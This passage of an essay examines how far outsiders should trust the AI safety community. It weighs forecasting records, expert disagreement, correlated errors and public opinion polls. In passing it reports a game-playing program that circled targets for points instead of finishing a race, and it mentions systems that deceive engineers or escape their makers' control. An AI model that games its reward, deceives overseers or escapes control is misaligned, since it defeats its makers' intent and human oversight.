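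She should also distinguish three kinds of knowledge. Suppose a town lies below an old dam. The best local judge of how much rain will fall may be bad at judging whether the dam will burst, and an engineer who understands the dam may not know whether sandbags would save the town. In AI, the rain corresponds to how capable the systems become, the burst dam to a catastrophe, and the sandbags to a policy meant to prevent the catastrophe or limit the damage. Nearly all the AI forecasts that anyone can score so far are about how capable the systems become.

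### Predicting what AI can do

People in the AI safety community got some early warnings right. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that a system might satisfy the letter of its goal in a way its makers never wanted. Two years later, researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to go round in circles hitting the same few targets, and it never finished the race.

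Other expectations were inaccurate. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its early language model GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it. The company released it that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some members of the community acknowledge larger errors in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews published by the research organisation FAR.AI that includes Filan's remark about oil companies. Jamie Bernardi said the field had originally pictured a machine that would reason its way to general intelligence from first principles, whereas today's systems get most of their ability from enormous amounts of training data. Alex Turner said language models had not turned out to be "literal genies" that always misread a request.

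A fairer test needs dated, numerical forecasts from several groups on the same questions, because anyone can pick a few hits or misses to suit an argument. The best early example is a 2022 tournament. Its 169 participants included experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by then. Four of the 38 were about what AI systems would achieve. The table gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened.

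| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, but the superforecasters did so by more. They gave the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, while the experts gave them 24.6 per cent.

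This is evidence that specialists saw something that clever generalists missed, though there is less of it than four rows suggest. All four results depended largely on how fast language models would improve, so someone who guessed that correctly would have done well on every row. The climate questions are another reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. In both fields the specialists expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did, perhaps because people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot of it. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

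Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked in about the bottom 3 per cent of the tournament. But individual forecasters in either group did no better than a simple formula that assumed nothing would change.

More recent scores show much the same pattern for AI forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had predicted much too slow a pace of progress, AI experts somewhat too slow, and the heads of AI companies slightly too fast. He had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94 per cent by September.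 Todd belongs to the community he was grading, but he published his misses along with the numbers, which are easy to check.

From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about a measure kept by METR, the evaluation group. METR records how long software tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. When the survey opened, the best model managed tasks of 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours.

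The same panel expects human-level AI to take decades. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If it arrives, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Most of the progress the forecasters expected on one benchmark over eight months arrived in under three weeks, so they should probably doubt their longer forecasts too, but that error doesn't show what the right date is.

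### A group that changed its dates

The AI Futures Project, which wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, has forecast AI progress in more detail than almost anyone. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to 75 per cent.

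The group has moved its dates in both directions. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland pushed their dates back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. One milestone they track is the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

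Less than three months later, the forecasters changed their minds sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these figures, the forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Under Kokotajlo's model, their most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Before that, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50 per cent. They looked for the fault in their model but could not firmly conclude what it was.

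A single surprise of this size doesn't discredit a model, since an event that a forecaster rates at 4 per cent should happen about once in 25 times. The group also announced its own mistake, which few forecasters do. METR's estimate is also imprecise. METR considered any figure from 1.3 to 3 plausible, and if the true figure is at the bottom of that range, the result is much less surprising. Even so, somebody who planned a law in August around the group's dates would have had to discard the timetable in November. A rule that takes effect when a system passes a stated test of ability avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about the year.

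The evidence so far suggests that people who took fast AI progress seriously deserve more trust about capabilities than superforecasters or the general public do. But the heads of AI companies did at least as well, so this kind of knowledge isn't unique to the AI safety community.

### Predicting a catastrophe, or the effects of a policy

Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, since none has happened. Someone who puts the chance of one by 2100 at 20 per cent and someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent can both feel that an ordinary year fits their view.

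Those figures are close to what people really believe. In one exercise, experts who worried about AI predicted a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while sceptics, most of them superforecasters, predicted 0.12 per cent. The two groups then worked together to find questions about events before 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. Neither group changed its estimate much, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap between them by only about one percentage point.

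The people with the best short-term record do not agree about the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy in the 2022 tournament with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. A defender of the AI safety community could fairly object that many of the 38 questions were about hydrogen, bioweapons and the like, and that being right about AI should count for more. If AI arrives sooner, there is also less time to learn how to control it, so someone who was right about the speed has some claim to be heard about the danger. But the chance of catastrophe also depends on much else, such as whether engineers can detect a system that is deceiving them and whether governments react in time. Being right on four questions about exams and mathematics is little evidence of good judgment about either.

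Some members of the community helped to start OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which was a very large bet on the community's ability to predict what a policy will do. Five of the 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the existence of these three companies was probably a bad thing, because they might be racing each other towards the systems the community feared. Bernardi was more positive about OpenAI, since ChatGPT gave the world early experience of AI and made politicians pay attention. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the companies, so people may never agree on whether starting them was a mistake. Still, this record is awkward for people who ask others to trust their judgement about strategy. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, said that the community "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

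Effective altruists have a better record where somebody can check the results. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, describe how the charity Giving What We Can estimated in 2009 how much good each dollar spent on deworming children did. It revised the estimate in 2012 because its figures contained serious errors and the treatment worked less well than people had thought. The movement's founders in this field were mostly philosophers and former hedge-fund staff. One effective altruist asked the researchers how far "a smart but non-expert person" could get by reading. In global health such a person can get quite far, because trials and medical reviewers catch many of the mistakes, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have no equivalent checks.

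A funder or journalist can apply this test by asking a group for every dated forecast it has made, including the wrong ones, and sorting them into capabilities, catastrophe and policy. If nearly all of them are about capabilities, the group has shown that it can predict what AI will be able to do, but not that it can predict catastrophe or the effects of policy.

### Whether other specialists agree

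An outsider usually does best to believe specialists when nearly all of them agree. If they disagree, she has to choose among them, so she should know what they disagree about.

The 17 interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, and the interviewer was surprised by how divided the field was. Seven people broadly accepted the usual story, in which a system with the wrong goals seizes control of the world, while two rejected it. Nora Belrose put the chance of such a takeover at about 1 per cent. She worried more that AI would make inequality extreme and permanent, and put the chance of that at about 5 per cent. Gillian Hadfield feared that machines that cannot follow social rules would destroy the trust that banks and courts depend on.

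They were just as divided about remedies. Seven stressed regulation and two were unenthusiastic about it. Three wanted to slow AI down in some way, but three also thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and only one advocated such a campaign. Belrose argued that a pause would force safety researchers to test their ideas on weak models, push research into places with looser rules, and make a sudden jump more likely once it ended.

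These counts are minimums, because the interviewer did not ask everyone about every topic. The sample is also small. Everyone in it took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, so it lacks both outright sceptics and the best-known pessimists. The field is therefore probably more divided than the interviews suggest.

Surveys of AI researchers in general reach far more people, but their results depend heavily on wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the date for even odds was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should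 be much closer together. The gap shows that these researchers do not have a firm date in mind.

They do take the danger seriously. In the same survey, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The next round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, collected answers in 2024, and its organisers summed up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The researchers were wrong about some important things. Todd notes that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

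So a legislator can say that AI researchers outside the AI safety community commonly regard extinction as a real possibility, but not that they agree on how likely it is, when it might happen or what to do.

### The same progress, read differently

On the day Lifland and colleagues moved their dates to 2027, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation and explained, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, why they read the evidence differently. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit how fast AI changes society.

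A doctor might doubt that superintelligence will cure nearly every disease within a few years, as some people expect, because the slow part is the years of clinical trials each candidate drug needs, not finding it. Kapoor and colleagues agree, and ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe. They reason about dangers in a similar way. They would spread effort over many defences, and they think society has most neglected resilience, its ability to absorb harm and recover. The idea goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute that counts electricity and the internet among "normal" technologies.

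They also question whether AI is about to automate AI research. Most tests of this use tasks where a computer can check the answer, and AI has improved very fast at those. They see a "growing chasm" on long, messy tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write it up, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

This conflicts with METR's estimate less than it might seem to, because an AI that cannot write a good paper by itself may still double a laboratory's speed by writing code and running experiments. The disagreement is about whether the remaining human work will limit overall progress, and future rounds of both measurements should help settle that.

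So far, the evidence on the economy supports Kapoor and colleagues. Even Todd, who expects much faster change, grants that AI has not yet had large effects on growth or employment. But Kapoor and colleagues' argument is weaker for sudden disasters. Slow institutions would delay a new drug, which a hospital has to approve before it helps anyone, but they would not delay a person who uses AI to make a virus or a system that escapes its makers' control, because neither needs approval.

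This dispute is useful for judging the AI safety community because well-informed people accept the rapid progress and still reach different conclusions about policy. A group that says anyone who understood the technology would support its bill should be able to explain where these three go wrong.

### Whether they reached their views separately

Fifty experts who sign a letter look more convincing than one. How much more depends on where they got their opinions.

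Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors studied how people in AI safety come to share beliefs. They examined web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that these build the community and produce its knowledge at the same time, and that each process strengthens the other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at an AI company. In her spare time she uses the same forums to read papers about making models safer. No one deceives her, but her career advisers, the forecasters she trusts and the people who judge her work may all have learned from one another.

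Members learn from the same texts and teachers, which explains why they agree but doesn't show whether they are right. Medical students also share textbooks and teachers, but their patients' outcomes eventually reveal errors in the textbooks.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives more detail on the ties between AI safety funders and researchers. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving alone, which is also Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI. Funders and researchers often share offices, houses and sometimes beds in a few neighbourhoods around San Francisco and London. Many publish on LessWrong or other sites without formal peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, defends this by saying that even the quickest conference takes about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three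 years in the rest of the world". His complaint about conferences is fair, but publishing this way also means that most of the people who check a result already share its author's outlook.

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is doing by taking apart its inner workings, illustrates the danger. It was the most popular research direction in the 17 interviews, with six people for it and two against. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm "misguided" and blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its work in the area. The research may yet pay off, but if Hendrycks is right, many researchers support it because of a few people's hunch.

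Four of the experts interviewed in *Big Picture AI Safety* complained that too many members of the AI safety community don't think for themselves and adopt the views of a few leaders, such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people defer without noticing.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Correlated errors are mistakes that members of a group share because they learned from the same sources or depend on the same people. The jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, shows how much they matter. It applies when a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each member is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

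Suppose eleven people judge independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time. A correct majority needs at least six of them to be right. The chance that exactly k of the eleven are right is C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from eleven. Adding this up for k from 6 to 11 gives about 0.92, so the majority is right much more often than any one member.

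Now suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that all eleven simply follow one source, say a famous report, which is itself right 70 per cent of the time. In that case the vote is only as good as the report. In the other 40 per cent of cases they judge independently, as before. The chance that the majority is right is now

0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.92 ≈ 0.42 + 0.37 = 0.79.

More than half of what the group added is lost, and adding members can't restore it. With a thousand people instead of eleven, the independent part rises from 92 per cent to almost 100, but the total is still only 0.42 + 0.40 = 0.82. However many people sign, there is still an 18 per cent chance that they all followed the report and it was wrong.

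For example, six people signed the November forecast, and all of them now expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027. But they wrote that METR's estimate was the biggest single influence on them. A journalist who interviewed all six would hear six intelligent interpretations of largely the same estimate. She would learn more from someone who had measured the speed-up in another way.

The theorem depends on four assumptions. The question must have a right answer, so the theorem applies to whether a model can help to make a virus but not to how much risk is worth taking, which is partly a matter of values. People must say what they really think. Each must be right more often than not, because otherwise a majority can be right less often than a single member. Eleven independent people who are each right 40 per cent of the time produce a correct majority only about 25 per cent of the time. They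 must also judge independently.

Self-selection threatens the last two assumptions together. If a thousand people read an argument that AI will probably kill everyone, and only the hundred who find it convincing take jobs in AI safety, a poll of those workers will find that all of them believe the argument. The result would be the same whether the argument was sound or contained a subtle mistake that one reader in ten fails to notice, in which case all hundred would have missed it.

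The hundred could still be right, since they may have joined because they understood the argument best. But their number is not evidence either way. Better evidence would come from people who studied the question before they had an opinion, people who joined and later left, and specialists paid to look for flaws in the argument.

### Cremer and Kemp

Carla Zoe Cremer, at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp, at a similar centre in Cambridge, accused their own field of existential risk research of resting on a narrow set of values. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that the field's most influential work combines three beliefs, which together they called the "techno-utopian approach". Transhumanism is the view that there is value in humans becoming something beyond human. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should make the sum of well-being as large as possible,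 partly by bringing more happy beings into existence. Strong longtermism is the view that the far future has overwhelming weight in some of our choices.

They had some evidence that these beliefs are unusual. In a survey of philosophers, fewer than a quarter favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the main transhumanist association, 90 per cent of respondents were men. The beliefs also affect what counts as a disaster. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a world in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology. Most people would probably find it odd to call the second a catastrophe.

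Cremer and Kemp granted that an unrepresentative view may still be correct. They objected to relying on a single such view when its supporters influence governments and speak for humanity. In a revised version (2024), they proposed that researchers separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of what would be bad about it.

The charge is much stronger against some AI safety arguments than others. Someone who only wants the people now alive to stay alive needs none of the three beliefs, but anyone who argues that even a tiny risk outweighs every benefit, because trillions of future lives are at stake, relies on at least one of them and should say so.

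The paper's history before publication bears more directly on independence. In a forum post also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than twenty reviewers, and that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. She wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop it, largely because they feared it would offend funders such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). She and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified. She added that other people had thanked them privately but did not want to be named.

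Several funders replied within days. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, wrote that he was sorry and offered to fund detailed criticism of the movement's ideas. Another grantmaker promised not to count the paper against its authors in his decisions. A third wrote that whoever had warned them about funders did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of another fund said the fund wanted to pay for such critiques.

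One commenter was less sympathetic and thought the paper asserted more than it argued and had brought the hostility on itself. He asked what "tried to prevent" publication meant, and whether anyone had really threatened to withdraw money. These are reasonable questions, and Cremer does not answer them in her account, which names none of the people who pressured her. He also suggested that funders have a duty to limit the reach of wrong and harmful ideas. Others objected strongly, and one warned that this view could "lead to some pretty dark places".

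The funders' replies were generous, and there is no evidence that any of them punished the authors. But for the jury theorem, it doesn't matter why people withhold dissent. If senior scholars wrongly believe they will lose grants for criticizing funders, they will stay silent, and outsiders will see more agreement than exists. A promise in a comment thread helps correct that belief, but a list of critics who kept their funding for years would help much more.

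### Critics and companies

The AI safety community's opponents should face the same tests, and so should the companies.

Todd found that people who run AI companies have the best record on capabilities. They are also the least independent, because their wealth depends on what others believe about their products. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that lawyers, policy staff and press officers checked research papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be approved. Another former researcher there said it was much easier to publish a claim about how good AI would be than one about its downsides. A senator who hears ten company scientists testify that a product is safe should ask how many independent opinions that represents, as with ten signatures on an open letter.

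Sceptics share sources and habits too. For years most academics dismissed worries about existential risk as "very fringe", in the words of the AI professor David Krueger, and some surely did so because everyone around them did. Sceptics have also often misjudged what AI would be able to do. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made one of the few forecasts to get AI's progress in mathematics right. Gary Marcus, among the best-known critics of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

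Kapoor and colleagues are in a better position because they committed to tests that could prove them wrong. But they designed those tests themselves, and they are founding an organisation on the idea that bottlenecks matter. If AI agents begin to produce research papers that expert reviewers accept, anyone who relied on their advice should ask them what they got wrong and what they have changed, just as she would ask the AI Futures Project about November.

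## Step three: find out what the public thinks, before and after it is informed

A group can know a great deal about AI and still be badly wrong about the public. Lenin's first premise was a claim about what workers could not see by themselves. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim about the public and AI. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to turn public unease about AI into political pressure. Their paper argues that spreading the warning of extinction more widely isn't enough, because "much of the population may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with it".

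Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons: people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about a danger that nobody has experienced. The reason about death is the weakest, because it relies on terror management theory, and a large group of laboratories could not reproduce the effect found in one of that theory's best-known experiments. People also marched against nuclear weapons in huge numbers, though Trippenbach and colleagues answer that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima by then.

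In Quinnipiac's September poll, a large majority were concerned about AI threatening human survival, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people cannot engage with the danger. But the poll doesn't show that they would have thought of the danger unaided, because the pollster named it and newspapers, films and campaigners had been raising it for years. Nobody will now find a public that has heard nothing about dangerous AI, and Lenin's premise was hard to test for a similar reason. Polls can still show whether people take the danger seriously when somebody raises it, and what they consider more important.

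News reports about such polls often mix up four things: how worried people are, what they worry about, how much AI affects their vote, and which policy they want. A nurse may think AI does more harm than good, worry mainly that her son will prefer a chatbot to his friends, vote based on housing costs, and want the government to test new models. A campaigner who knows only her first answer can easily guess the other three wrong.

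### How worried people are

The best comparison of the public with specialists is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. It found the experts among people who had written papers for or spoken at 21 AI conferences.

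| Share who said this | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| I am more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| I am highly concerned about AI causing job losses | 56% | 25% |
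| I am highly concerned about AI weakening connections between people | 57% | 37% |
| I am highly concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |

So the public is much more cautious than the people who build and study AI. This is roughly the reverse of Lenin's picture, in which the educated few saw a danger and the many did not. But these experts are not the AI safety community, and many of them make their living from the technology. Where they work seems to affect their answers. Sixty per cent of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private firms. The experts' results also describe only those who replied, because nobody knows the profession's make-up well enough to correct for those who didn't.

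The public's caution has hardly changed since. In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked another 5,023 adults the question about concern and excitement for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). *Key Findings About How Americans View Artificial Intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half were more concerned than excited and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned.

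NBC News (2026) polled 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March 2026 and found that 57 per cent thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, while 34 per cent thought the opposite. Respondents also rated their feelings about various people and institutions. Negative ratings exceeded positive ones by 20 points for AI and by 18 points for the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Transformer used this comparison to show how unpopular AI had become, but most voters who disliked AI did so mildly. For AI, 27 per cent of voters were neutral and only 22 per cent felt *very* negative, compared with 47 per cent who felt very negative about ICE.

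People can also hold views that look inconsistent. When Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March, 57 per cent thought AI was advancing too fast, yet 44 per cent were optimistic about its future and 41 per cent were pessimistic.

### What they worry about

People are usually uneasy about AI for reasons other than extinction. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the main reasons Americans gave in their own words for calling AI unsafe were that it produces false information, that criminals and other bad actors can misuse it, and that nobody controls or regulates it enough. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) found that 63 per cent of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56 per cent thought it hurt job creation. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53 per cent of Americans were very or extremely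 concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier.

In a Seismic study in October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn at random from eighteen, and asked which would most and least make them want to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person did this fifteen times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Transformer overstated this result when it reported that existential risk came last among worries in every demographic group, because people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of the six themes.

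A forced choice of this kind ranks messages against one another but does not measure how worried people are, since one message has to come last even if people find them all alarming. A mother might think extinction entirely possible and still sign the petition about her children first, because she knows what she wants done about that problem. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves note that around 60 per cent of people in various polls are concerned about humans losing control of AI. A campaigner can use the test to choose which leaflet to print, but a legislator should not use it to decide which dangers the public takes seriously.

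The public and specialists see some dangers very differently. People who study catastrophic risk often put AI-assisted biological weapons near the top of their lists. Yet *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that when Seismic surveyed 10,000 people in five countries, they expected AI to do the most good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention. The two views are compatible, because the same system might help one laboratory make a vaccine and another make a virus. But the survey result suggests that most people have not heard the case for worrying about AI-assisted biological weapons.

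Anyone who wants to halt AI on the public's behalf also has to consider the benefits people expect from it, such as medical advances. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adults conducted between 17 February and 20 March. Of these, 57 per cent expected AI to have a good effect on medical research over ten years, and 16 per cent expected a bad one. For mental health, 17 per cent expected a good effect and 48 per cent a bad one.

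### How much it matters to their vote

Pollsters get very different answers about AI's political importance depending on how they ask. Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters to choose the single biggest issue from a list of sixteen. In a poll reported by EconoTimes, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC let people name as many important issues as they liked. The British firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media (2026).

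| Poll in 2026 | What people had to do | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March | Choose the most important of nine issues | AI was not on the list |
| Echelon Insights, June | Choose the biggest of sixteen issues | 1% (4% as first or second choice) |
| AP-NORC, October | Say which issues were among the most important to their vote | 35% (economy: 85%) |
| Public First, reported in June | Name top concerns for the next five years | Just over a third |

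A third of voters count AI among their most important issues, but only one in a hundred puts it first, so a campaigner and an industry lobbyist can each truthfully cite a figure that suits them. The public cares about AI but cares more about prices. The lower figure probably matters more to a senator, because each voter has a single vote and most will base it on something else.

That may be changing. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* describes a survey in which AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had risen faster than any other over the past year. AI can also reach voters through the data centres built near them. CBS News (2026) found in its exit poll that Ohioans who opposed data centres in their community voted for Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won the Senate race. But in the Annenberg survey, 57 per cent of Democrats opposed a data centre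 in their area, compared with only 38 per cent of Republicans. Many of those Ohioans would therefore have voted for Brown anyway, so the poll does not show that data centres won him the race.

### Which policy they want

On regulation, the public and the experts largely agree. About six in ten American adults told Pew they worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, as did 56 per cent of the experts. Among the public, 64 per cent of Democrats and 55 per cent of Republicans shared this worry. In the Annenberg survey, 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26 per cent thought it had done about the right amount and 8 per cent too much. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to say it had done too little, but 53 per cent of them did.

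Lenin complained that his party's leaders lagged behind the masses, and on this question Congress seems to lag behind the voters. But wanting more regulation is not the same as wanting a particular law. McClain and colleagues found that 62 per cent of the public and 53 per cent of the experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. When Annenberg asked whether Washington or the states should take the lead, which is one of the main disputes in Congress, about half chose Washington, 15 per cent chose the states, and a third were not sure.

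Few polls have asked about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and reported that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proved safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent favoured the current course of fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a halt and published the results while collecting signatures for a statement calling for one.

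### How the question and the sponsor shape the answer

The institute's 64 per cent includes both people who would welcome superintelligence next year if engineers could prove it safe and people who would forbid it for ever. "Until proven safe" is also easy to accept because it leaves open what would count as proof, who would judge it, and what people would go without in the meantime. Quinnipiac did somewhat better in September by mentioning a drawback. EconoTimes reports that 86 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. That is strong support, but most people don't know what they would go without if development slowed.

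Sponsors influence results mainly through the questions they choose and the findings they put in the headline. Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025) is a set of slides on American opinion hosted by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally wants technology adopted faster. According to one slide, more people expect AI to make things better than worse. The voters in NBC's poll, by contrast, thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Both findings could be correct, because a person may expect AI to improve most things and still think that a small chance of disaster makes it a bad bet, which is the reasoning behind the threshold p > B/L.

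The Seismic Foundation leans the other way. It announced in its press release *On the Razor's Edge* that people expected AI to make almost everything they care about worse, and that five groups were close to taking civic action. But its own respondents expected AI to help prevent pandemics, which most people presumably care about. This doesn't mean that Seismic or Public First invented anything. A journalist who receives such a poll should ask for the full questionnaire, including the questions left out of the press release, and look for at least one poll on the same subject by somebody with no stake in it.

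Small differences in wording matter even when nobody has an agenda. Longterm Wiki summarises a YouGov poll from mid-2025 in which 43 per cent worried that AI might contribute to human extinction. Quinnipiac's figure a year later was 73 per cent, but its wording was AI systems that "could threaten human survival". Some of the 30-point difference may be a real change in opinion, but extinction is also a stronger word than a threat to survival. Separating the two effects requires asking the same question twice.

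### What people expect to happen

People's answers also depend on how fast they think AI will improve. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) compares the company's staff with American adults, both polled in August. Of the staff who replied, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

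This is useful to anyone who believes the public is simply uninformed. Ordinary people had a fair idea of what AI can do now, and disagreed with the staff about the future. The staff are a self-selected group with a financial interest in rapid progress, though forecasters who expected it have the better record so far. If the staff are right, many people have formed their views on regulation while picturing a weaker technology than the one they will get. If they expected more, they might want stricter rules or they might become keener on the medical benefits, and polls of uninformed people cannot show which.

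### Does learning about AI change minds?

People who know AI well tend to like it more. Civiqs found that the most frequent users had very positive opinions of it. In the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025), familiarity with AI tools and people's feelings about them mattered more than age, sex or income. But the enthusiasm may have come before the use, because people who dislike AI avoid it. Using a chatbot to write emails also doesn't teach people whether engineers can control a superintelligent AI, so these findings don't show that worry comes from ignorance.

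Experiments give better evidence because the researchers decide who sees what. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about catastrophic risk became more concerned about it, and no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the idea that most people cannot engage with the danger. But respondents worried more about the immediate harms whichever headlines they had read, and reading a headline informs people less than hearing both sides would.

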